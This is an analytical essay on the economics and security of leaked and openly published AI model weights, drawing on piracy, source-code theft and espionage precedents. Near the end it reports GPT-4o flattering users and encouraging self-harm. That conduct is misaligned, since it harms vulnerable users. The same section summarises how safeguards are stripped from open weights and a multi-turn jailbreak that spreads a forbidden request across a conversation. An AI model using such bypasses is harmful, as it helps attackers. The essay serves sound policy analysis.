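In this example, protection is profitable only if more than about 30 percent of the pirates would buy the program if they couldn't copy it. That threshold assumes that existing buyers keep paying even when they could copy it too.

Takeyama's *The Welfare Implications of Unauthorized Reproduction of Intellectual Property* (1994) found that copying can even leave everyone better off, because it lets the seller in effect charge different customers different prices. People who value the program highly buy it, while others get it free and add to its network of users. A 1995 study by Moshe Givon, Vijay Mahajan and Eitan Muller estimated that pirates' influence on other people generated about 80 percent of sales of spreadsheets and word processors in Britain.

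These results apply to weights only if people use the copies openly. A public leak might attract programmers who write tools for the model, and some of them might later pay for its successor. A spy agency that runs a stolen model in secret adds nothing to the developer's network. The benefit should also shrink as a product matures, since one more user makes little difference to a network that already has millions.

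### Denuvo and the first twelve weeks

Denuvo is a copy-protection system for computer games that publishers use mainly to protect sales just after release. In a study published in the journal Entertainment Computing, William Volckmann estimated how much they lose when it fails. According to WN Hub, a games industry site, he analyzed 86 Denuvo games released on the Steam store between September 2014 and December 2022:

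| When hackers crack the game | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| In the week of release | 20% |
| Six weeks after release | 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Almost none |

A simple comparison of cracked and uncracked games could mislead if hackers targeted the most popular ones first. heise online's *Games* reports that price and user ratings did not explain how quickly hackers cracked a game, which makes it more likely that the cracks caused the losses. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that Volckmann saw "little justification" for keeping Denuvo longer than three months, partly because players dislike its technical side effects.

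Denuvo may no longer provide even those three months. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reported that hackers cracked six protected games in about a day in early September 2026. One of them, Mortal Kombat 1, had been on sale since 2023, so its publisher probably lost little. But a hacker called voices38 had needed only a month to crack a new game, Pragmata, and the protection on a new Lego Batman game failed almost immediately after release.

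Denuvo then sued voices38 over cracks for 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Ten days later, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that another group had apparently shut down, with one member citing concern about legal action. If that was the reason, the lawsuit discouraged hackers whom Denuvo hadn't sued.

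Volckmann's estimates support the view that a developer needs to keep its weights exclusive only while they matter. But a game loses value because most people who wanted it at full price have bought it within twelve weeks, whereas a model loses value only when someone releases a better one. Even then, unlike an old game, the model can still be dangerous.

### Programs that stay on the seller's machines

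The film industry eventually earned more by changing what it sold than by improving its copy protection. Americans spent $62.2 billion on home entertainment in 2025, only $870 million of it on buying discs, according to Luminate's *Is DVD the New Vinyl?*. Most of the rest went to streaming and other digital services. Pirates still copy streamed films, since the films still have to reach the viewer's screen. Streaming competes with piracy by offering thousands of films for a monthly fee, much as Biddle and colleagues had advised.

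Subscriptions alone don't stop customers from getting a copy of a program either. Adobe moved Photoshop and its other design software to subscriptions in 2013, but the programs still ran on customers' computers, so pirates could keep cracking them. But Google's search engine runs on Google's machines and users see only the results, so they have no copy to crack. Developers sell access to closed AI models in the same way.

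Even then, imitators can study what the program sends out. Blizzard, which makes the online game World of Warcraft, gave players the part that draws the game on their screens and kept the part that runs the game world on its own servers. Hobbyists observed the messages between the two parts and wrote replacement servers. In 2010 an American court ordered the operator of one such service to pay Blizzard about $88 million. The replacements were often incomplete, and Blizzard kept millions of paying subscribers. Hosting protected Blizzard's server program but couldn't prevent others from building similar ones, just as it can't prevent distillation.

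### How far the comparison holds for weights

Four differences matter most:

| | A film on DVD | Closed weights on the developer's servers | Weights on customers' machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a copy | Every buyer | The developer and its cloud providers | Each of those customers as well |
| What it takes to use a copy | A cheap player | Many data-center chips, for the largest models | Anything from a phone to a data center |
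| How long it stays valuable | Often decades | Months for competition, longer for misuse | The same |
| What one secret copy can do | Almost nothing | Possibly great harm | Possibly great harm, if the model is capable enough |

A film is worth pirating for years, and a single break of CSS, the encryption on DVDs, exposed more than 4,000 films. A theft of weights exposes one model, and its successor is safe if the developer gets the intruder out. Otherwise the successor is vulnerable too, as new keys were under AACS, the encryption on Blu-ray discs. Replacing the keys didn't remove the weakness, because each new set went into players that the attackers already knew how to take apart.

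The size of a large model does little to stop the public from sharing it. Kimi K3 is about 2,400 times as big as a compressed film was in 2000, but home connections have sped up by even more than that. The chips needed to run the model are a bigger obstacle.

A leaked frontier model could be easier to police than a leaked song because few people could run it at home, and most would depend on someone with a data center. A pirate service would share Napster's weakness, a central operator that a court can shut down. This protection would fail if the operator were in a country that tolerated it, or if engineers compressed the model enough to run on ordinary computers. Muse Spark Open already runs on two desktops.

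The HDCP leak is a warning against relying too heavily on hardware requirements to stop thieves from using what they steal. In *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010), the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted a report that piracy might not follow at once, because using the key required custom hardware. In 2011, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany built a working device from a circuit board that cost about €200. AI chips are much more expensive, but a thief can rent them by the hour.

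### Weights on customers' machines

Some customers want to run a model on their own equipment. A bank may not want to send its records to another company, an army may need the model to work without an internet connection, and a model on a phone can respond faster because it doesn't have to contact a server. A developer that allows this has the same problem the studios had, because the customer's machine must hold both the weights and the means to use them.

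Protection has often failed for the small models in phone apps. For "Mind Your Weight(s)", a 2021 study, Zhichuang Sun and colleagues searched nearly 47,000 Android apps for machine-learning models. They found that 41 percent of the apps with such models didn't protect them at all, and they used fairly simple methods to extract models from 66 percent of the apps that did. Most of these models were worth far less than a frontier model, so their owners had little reason to protect them well. A better-funded developer could use secure enclaves, but these are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine, as a customer has.

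A developer with a few large customers has one advantage over a film studio because it knows who they are. It can sign a contract with each, inspect their data centers and put a different hidden mark in every copy. Biddle and colleagues thought such marks more practical than systems in which every playback device must check for a mark, because the seller can keep the method secret. But they warned that someone with several marked copies can compare or average them to damage the marks. The marks would discourage a customer's employee from posting the weights online, but they would not deter a state that meant to keep its copy secret.

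### A thief who wants a single copy

A studio loses at most one sale when one person unlocks a film and watches it alone, so studios' losses from piracy depended on how many people shared the film. A state that steals model weights, however, can benefit from a single copy without sharing it.

The record of piracy therefore makes closed weights look easier to obtain than they are, because a state has to break into a guarded system to get them instead of buying a disc. The studios' success after DeCSS also makes theft look less harmful than it could be, because they measured success in sales. A developer's sales could stay high while a rival government used its model to attack power grids.

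A secret copy is also harder to detect. Studios and game publishers learn quickly when someone has broken their protection, because pirates publish the results. Denuvo could count the 26 games in its lawsuit, but an AI developer can't count the models that intelligence services have copied.

### Stolen source code

Source code, the human-readable form of a program, may be a better comparison. Software companies usually ship only the compiled program and keep the source code on their own servers, and both spies and hobbyists have stolen it. In 2003 a hacker broke into the game company Valve's network and took the source code of its unfinished game Half-Life 2, and the code soon appeared online. Valve released the game in November 2004 and sold millions of copies. In January 2023 about 45 gigabytes of source code leaked from Yandex, Russia's largest search company. Outsiders learned a lot about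 how Yandex ranked websites, but it remained Russia's leading search engine. A rival with the code would still have needed data, servers, engineers and users.

A more damaging theft came to light in January 2012, when the security company Symantec acknowledged that intruders had stolen source code from it in 2006. The code included pcAnywhere, a program for controlling computers remotely, and Symantec advised customers to disable it until the company could fix its flaws. The public hadn't known about the theft for six years, and someone who stole model weights would have the same chance to look for faults in private.

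The worst outcome for an owner came when the thief already had everything else it needed to use the stolen software. American Superconductor (AMSC) supplied the control software and electronics for wind turbines made by the Chinese company Sinovel, its largest customer. In 2011 Sinovel recruited an AMSC engineer in Austria, who gave it the source code. Sinovel could then run its turbines without paying AMSC. According to American prosecutors, AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. A jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, and the company agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million.

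Sinovel had turbines that needed the software, and it used the code without sharing it widely or building a better version. A company with plenty of chips and customers but no good enough model might profit from stolen weights in the same way. Yandex's rivals had no comparable fleet of machines that needed its code.

Weights are easier to use than most source code. Engineers may need months to understand a large stolen program, adapt it to their own systems and connect it to the right data, whereas a thief with suitable chips can start using a stolen model as soon as it is running. But code often stays useful for longer, because parts of a large program can remain in use for decades. Developers replace their best models within months, so a stolen copy soon falls behind.

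These examples are also a biased sample, because in each one the thief published the code, boasted about it or got caught. If quiet thefts are more common and do more harm, the public record understates how serious source code theft is.

### Evidence that would show which precedent fits

Researchers could usefully compare how often weights are stolen or leaked, per model per year of exposure, when developers keep models on their own servers and when they place them on customers' machines. If models on customers' machines lost their weights much more often, the history of copy protection would be a good guide to those models but a poor guide to the ones on developers' servers. Collecting enough cases will take years. Even if developers ran closed models for a combined 50 years without detecting a theft, the true rate could still be as high as 6 percent a year, or about 12 percent if they detected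 only half of all thefts.

Researchers could use Volckmann's method to study how much a developer's revenue depends on exclusivity. Closed frontier models have not leaked often enough for a direct study, but open models often match closed ones some months after release. Researchers could measure how many customers leave a closed model when an equally good open one appears, and whether fewer leave if the closed model is already a year old. If most customers stayed, as many film buyers did, the developer's service and reputation would matter more than the secrecy of its weights. An open model is an imperfect substitute for a leaked copy, however, because businesses can use it without fear of a lawsuit.

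No one could tell from revenue whether a state was secretly using a stolen model. The best evidence would come from cases like Sinovel's, in which investigators found the stolen file running on the thief's equipment. Investigators could look for a hidden watermark in a rival's model, or test whether it gave almost the same probabilities as the original for thousands of unusual prompts. Distillation alone would be unlikely to produce so close a match. Both tests require access to the rival's model.

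## Who gained when weights became public

Films and games are only a rough guide to AI, but the weights of AI models themselves have often reached the public, sometimes through leaks and more often because their developers published them. The first to benefit are people who can run the files, and that group has changed as the files have grown:

| Model | How the weights got out | Size of the files | What could run it soon afterwards |
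|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | Leak, October 2022 | A few gigabytes | One gaming graphics card |
| Meta's LLaMA, largest version | Leak, March 2023 | 130 gigabytes | One data-center chip, after compression |
| An older Mistral model | Leak, January 2024 | Under 50 gigabytes, already compressed | Two high-end graphics cards |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Release, January 2025 | Nearly 700 gigabytes | A server with eight data-center chips |
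| Kimi K3 | Release, July 2026 | 1,560 gigabytes | A server with eight newer chips |

Hobbyists could run the leaked models at home. R1 and K3 need a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people use them through a company that has one.

### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI sold subscriptions to a service that generated stories and images. It made its image model by further training Stable Diffusion, an open model, on anime-style art. In October 2022, days after the image service launched, intruders took the model's weights and code, which soon spread through file-sharing networks.

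Hobbyists then mixed the leaked weights into other models. Two models that both descend from Stable Diffusion have the same layout, so a short program can average them number by number:

new weight = α × leaked weight + (1 − α) × other weight

With α at 0.5, the merged model produces images somewhat like those of both parents but contains almost none of the exact numbers in the leaked file, so a website that checks for identical copies won't detect it. Many of the anime models that people shared over the following year were derived from NovelAI's in this way.

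The company tried copyright notices. A Hugging Face user's post, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes a complaint that NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, reportedly sent to Google on November 12 about sites offering the leaked files, though other users dismissed the post as spam from someone unconnected with Anlatan. GitHub (2022) published another NovelAI notice on November 30, about eight weeks after the leak, when people were still sharing the model.

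Takedowns may work even less well now. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub. But one programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other languages, and that version stayed up.

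NovelAI lost control of its model but stayed in business and released better ones. Its subscribers were also paying for a convenient service, which the leaked files didn't provide.

### Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights to approved researchers under a noncommercial license. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a report that called this the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta didn't deny the leak and said it would keep sharing models with researchers.

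Within weeks, outsiders had LLaMA running on machines that Meta hadn't designed it for. The largest version, with 65 billion weights, ran on a single Nvidia A100 chip, and a version with 13 billion ran on a MacBook, according to Mondaq's *Llama Drama*. Willison (2023) reported in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that the smallest version took about 10 seconds to produce each token on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card, and 26 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. At that speed the phone would need almost an hour to write 100 words, but programmers soon made the software much faster.

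Researchers at Stanford University trained a version of LLaMA called Alpaca to follow instructions. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the time, notes that they held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. It points out the irony that people with bad intentions would use the leaked model anyway while conscientious researchers waited for permission. A leak therefore helps careful people less than a release would, because a company or university that respects the license can't openly build on stolen files.

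Meta wasn't selling LLaMA, so it had no revenue from the model to lose. It also benefited from the leak, because the tools that volunteers wrote for the leaked model worked with its successors too. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 and allowed most businesses to use it. The leak is the closest AI has come to the kind of piracy that helps the seller, though Meta might have released Llama 2 openly without it.

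### Mistral's old model

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in early tests it did as well as or better than Mixtral, the best open model from the French company Mistral, and that it beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that Miqu was a leaked Mistral model. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The employee had leaked a compressed copy despite its watermark.

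Mistral had trained Miqu on top of Meta's Llama 2, so it had also gained from published weights. Two of its founders had worked on the original LLaMA at Meta and brought that knowledge with them. The leak did Mistral no visible harm. By June 2024 investors valued the company at almost €6 billion, about three times its December valuation. Miqu was already an old model, and investors were betting on the next ones.

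All three companies kept their positions after their weights became public, but none of those models was the best in the world. NovelAI and Mistral had started from someone else's open weights, and Meta made its money from advertising. A company whose revenue depends on having the strongest model would have more to lose.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 was the first open model to come close to the best closed reasoning models. DeepSeek published it on January 20, 2025, under a license that let anyone use, change or sell it. The company charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

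A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, wiping out almost $600 billion of its market value. Investors feared that if a Chinese company could make such a model cheaply, developers would need fewer chips. The shares recovered, and Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody ended up using R1 for economically valuable work. Although they exaggerate, R1's limited use fits poorly with the size of the sell-off. Investors had also overlooked that free weights make chips more useful. Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 to their cloud customers within ten days of its release.

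OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31 for $4.40 per million output tokens and let people without a subscription try it. In June it cut the price of its larger o3 model by 80 percent. R1 probably added to the pressure to lower prices, but prices were already falling, and OpenAI also had to compete with Google.

Other companies could change R1 as well as run it. The search company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Governments responded mainly to DeepSeek's own service. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app, and Australia banned it from government devices. Neither measure affected copies on other companies' servers, which sent no data to DeepSeek.

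### Kimi K3

K3 had a stronger effect because it could do more paid work. When it came out in July 2026 it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. It also finished ahead of Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8, in a broader ranking while costing 40 percent less. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, compares prices at the launch:

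| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Closed | $50 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Open | $0.87 |

K3 costs less than a third as much per token as Fable, but the saving is smaller on tasks where K3 uses more tokens. If it uses twice as many, the job costs 60 percent as much as it would with Fable.

K3 also costs 17 times as much as DeepSeek V4, so publishing the weights doesn't by itself make a model cheap. Most of K3's early sellers charged the same price as Moonshot, though in theory competition should push the price down to the cost of running the model once anyone can sell it. Chips were scarce and larger sellers needed Moonshot's agreement, either of which could have kept the price up.

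American companies were building on Moonshot's models before K3. Gordon reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash used Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work. These companies got a model they could adapt without paying for its training.

Moonshot doesn't seem to have lost by giving up exclusive control of its models. It had already released several open models when it raised $2 billion in May at a valuation above $20 billion, about 100 times its annual revenue. After K3 launched, Moonshot had more customers than it could serve, so some of the business that went to other providers was business it had to turn away. Publishing the weights also made Moonshot known to businesses that would never have sent their data to a Chinese company's servers.

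American officials faced a harder choice. Axios argued that tougher safety rules might slow American developers while China caught up, and that restricting Chinese models could protect American companies at home but lose them users abroad. Gordon thought K3 might equally lead to looser rules for American developers or harsher measures against Chinese ones. By December the US government had accused Chinese developers of distillation and restricted their access to rented chips abroad. Those measures may delay later models, but they don't affect the copies of K3 that people already have.

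### Who earned the money

In 2024 NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, wrote that open weights "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". Measured by tokens processed, this had begun to happen by August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs mostly open models for other companies, was then processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. OpenAI's volume had probably grown by August, making the real difference smaller.

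Revenue was much more concentrated. Anthropic's was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day. To earn as much from 40 trillion tokens a day, Fireworks would have had to charge

$178 million ÷ 40 million = $4.45 per million tokens

for every token it processed, including customers' prompts, which usually cost much less than output. Even GLM-5.2's output sold for slightly less than that. Open models were therefore doing a great deal of work for little money, which is good for customers but gives the companies selling them less to invest.

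Anthropic had added most of its revenue since May 2025, while open models were catching up faster than ever. But nearly all of that growth came before K3, so it can't show whether customers will keep paying several times as much when an open model is nearly as good. Some investors feared that they wouldn't and that models would become a commodity with thin profits.

Cloud companies and chip makers get paid whichever model wins. A business that downloads K3 for free still has to rent or buy the chips, as Gordon notes, and by Epoch AI's estimate five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares of a market. American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800. Suppose ten companies sell an open model in equal amounts, and all of them rent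 their servers equally from three clouds:

| Market | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the model | 10 × 10² | 1,000 |
| Renting the servers | 3 × 33.3² | 3,333 |

Publishing the weights would make the first market competitive and leave the second as concentrated as before. This is what Teece's theory predicts for an invention that anyone can copy. It is harder to say whether cloud providers and chip makers gained most in practice, because they don't publish how much of their revenue comes from open models. They also sell a lot of computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, and would lose some of that business if open models took customers from those two companies.

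The same concentration gives governments some control over published models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that most American users get open weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, all of which are subject to American law. A ban on a dangerous model would push it underground and keep ordinary businesses from using it. Criminals and anyone with servers abroad could still use it, so the article also calls for cooperation with China.

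### What attackers gained

Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that a user can switch off the filters that check prompts and replies, and that enough further training can undo any model's built-in refusals. People have shared thousands of text models altered to refuse nothing. The worst documented harm comes from modified open image models, which have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

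In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had led GPT-4o to flatter users and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

Some open models will comply with forbidden requests after little tampering. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested several by spreading a forbidden request over a long conversation. Depending on the model, this got past the safeguards in 26 to 93 percent of attempts, two to ten times as often as making the request all at once. Google's Gemma 3 resisted better than Meta's Llama 3.3 or Alibaba's Qwen 3, so developers can make models more resistant. But the attack doesn't require the weights, and the test doesn't show how much better closed models would have resisted.

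On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns programs that let a model carry out an attack by itself. Security testers first developed these programs to find weaknesses before criminals did. The most common one, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The FBI says both criminals and state-backed groups use Artex.

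The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to the programs' availability "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It doesn't say how many attackers use open models and how many use resold access to closed ones. The difference matters because a developer can shut down a reseller's accounts but can't withdraw an open model.

The agency found nothing new in the attacks. The programs are fast, thorough and cheap, but they exploit known weaknesses and are easy to detect, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Lower prices can still lead to a lot of harm. Suppose an attempted break-in uses 10 million output tokens and succeeds once in 100 tries. At the July prices, each success would cost $50,000 with Fable, $15,000 with K3 and $870 with DeepSeek V4. If the cheaper models worked equally well, it would become profitable to use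 DeepSeek V4 to attack a small business with only a few thousand dollars to steal.

### What defenders and researchers gained

AI also helps people repair software. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the volunteers and companies that maintain Linux, the free operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Horne credited AI in general, so it's unclear how much open models contributed.

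Defenders may not need open models as much as attackers do. A large software company can get legitimate access to the best closed models, which attackers can use only by deceiving the developer. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that security researchers think this access may still leave defenders ahead, since open models trail closed ones by up to a year. Publishing weights helps defenders most when they can't use a closed model, for example because they aren't allowed to send their code to another company. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on AI systems that defend a network by themselves.

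The benefit to safety researchers is clearer. With a closed model they see only its answers, but with open weights they can also examine the calculations behind those answers, retrain the model and test what changes. Casper and colleagues cite studies of R1 that independent researchers could not have done on a closed model of similar ability.

Open models also let researchers test safeguards that might survive a release. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In one experiment, filtering out text about biological weapons took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training, and the resulting model resisted later attempts to teach it the missing knowledge. Another team found a filter ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. Filtering may also be unsuitable for preventing hacking, since defenders need much of the same knowledge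 as attackers.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* places a high value on safety research, even with models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Its main concern is that later, far more powerful AI could escape human control. It argues that open weights might prevent more deaths than they cause by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. The argument depends on how likely loss of control is and how much the research reduces that risk, and nobody has measured either. The harm from misuse would come first and fall on people who had no say in the release.

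Developers also differ widely in how much care they take before they publish weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared practices in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain and found no common safety standard for open models.

### What East Germany gained from spying

None of these cases resembles a state that steals weights and keeps them to itself. The best evidence on what a state gains from stolen technology comes from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in West German companies. The Stasi's foreign intelligence service kept a database of what they sent, and the database survived the collapse of the regime. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2017), an early version of a study by two economists, describes how they used it.

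The database lists 189,725 pieces of information from 1970 to 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign the items to 16 industries. They then compared the items with each industry's productivity, meaning how much it produced from a given amount of labor and equipment. In simplified form, they estimated

change in productivity gap over three years = β × information received ÷ industry's output + other factors

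A negative β means that industries with more stolen information caught up with West Germany faster, or fell behind more slowly. The other factors included patenting and the size of the initial gap. The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, so the economists also looked separately at information from informants already in place in 1970, and got a similar result. They also tested whether the same information predicted other countries' progress relative to West Germany. In general it didn't, as one would expect if only East Germany had it.

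The published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. In the early version's data, East German industry was about 35 percent as productive as West German industry in 1989, so a 13.3 percent reduction would have left it at about 30 percent. Twenty years of spying therefore narrowed the gap but left most of it in place. Electronics received by far the most information and still fell further behind, though the early version estimates that it would have done much worse without the spying.

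Most of the benefit came from a small number of valuable items. The Stasi graded some of its material and gave only 2.8 percent of that the top grade. Industries already close to the West German level also gained more, probably because their engineers could understand and use what they received.

Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research, since industries that received more stolen information went on to file fewer patents. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, because a company that copies a Western design has nothing new to patent, however hard its engineers worked. Even so, in an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson calls espionage "a way to keep up" and says it isn't a strategy for becoming a world leader.

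Gudrais reports in *The Seductions of Snooping* that the historian Kristie Macrakis reached a harsher conclusion. Macrakis found the Stasi's technological spying mostly futile as a way of overtaking the West, and thought East Germany should have invested in innovation. The economists call the program a success compared with how East Germany would have done without spying, while Macrakis asks whether it could have overtaken the West.

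### How far the East German case carries over

Chinese developers are closer to the American frontier than most East German industries were to West Germany's, so by this evidence they should gain more from what they steal. A file of weights resembles one of the Stasi's rare top-grade items, but it is much easier to use. Engineers had to turn the Stasi's documents into working factories, while weights can be put to work as soon as the thief has them running on suitable chips.

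The displacement of research matters more for a thief that wants to train its own successor to the stolen model. A company that can count on stealing a better model every year has less reason to pay for experiments, and may lose the staff who know how to run them. If the thefts then stop, it has an aging model and little ability to replace it. A Chinese developer with several domestic competitors would probably be more careful to keep up its own research than an East German state enterprise, because competitors that kept up theirs would overtake it.

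The study is least informative about how spying affects the victim. West German productivity didn't suffer, but the two Germanies traded little with each other, and their companies, unlike American and Chinese ones, rarely competed for the same customers. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) examines 164 publicly known incidents of spying on American companies, four-fifths of them for China's benefit. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40 percent within five years. Companies from which spies got nothing showed no such decline, which makes it more likely that the thefts were the cause.

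They also found that American exports in the affected industries fell by 60 percent over ten years, while China's showed no net gain. The American decline is hard to attribute to spying alone, because a theft usually hits one company and the figure covers its whole industry. But if the finding about China is right, victims can lose a great deal without the thief's country gaining much. Losses were largest in industries that spent little on research, where the stolen technology was likely to stay valuable. AI developers spend enormous sums on research and replace their models within months, so a single theft should hurt them less than it hurt the average company in the study.

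### What a leak at the frontier would add

Nobody has reported a full leak of a closed model that was the best in the world at the time. The public cases are a biased sample because developers mostly publish models they can share without much harm to their business, and the customers and researchers who leaked weights had received older or weaker models. DeepSeek and Moonshot also had little American business to lose. Anthropic or OpenAI might lose far more customers if its best model leaked, or might keep most of them because large businesses wouldn't risk using stolen software.

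Releases as good as K3 can provide part of the answer. Prices fall anyway as chips and software improve, so economists would need to compare tasks on which an open model matches the closed ones with tasks on which it doesn't:

effect of the release = change in price where it matches − change in price where it doesn't

If closed developers cut the price of coding by 40 percent after an open model's release, and the price of work the open model does badly by 25 percent, the release would account for about 15 points of the cut in coding prices. The same comparison would work for customer numbers. The price comparison would require developers to charge different prices for different kinds of work, or to publish the discounts they give large customers, which they seldom do.

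Better records of attacks would help too. Investigators sometimes recover the programs an attacker used and the address of the model those programs called. If agencies such as the NCSC published how often attackers used open models, resold closed models or stolen models, governments could tell whether controls on releases or on accounts would prevent more harm.

Evidence of secret theft will take the longest to emerge. Glitz and Meyersson could count what the Stasi had stolen only because East Germany collapsed and researchers gained access to the Stasi's files. An intelligence service that runs a stolen model today has no reason to open its records.
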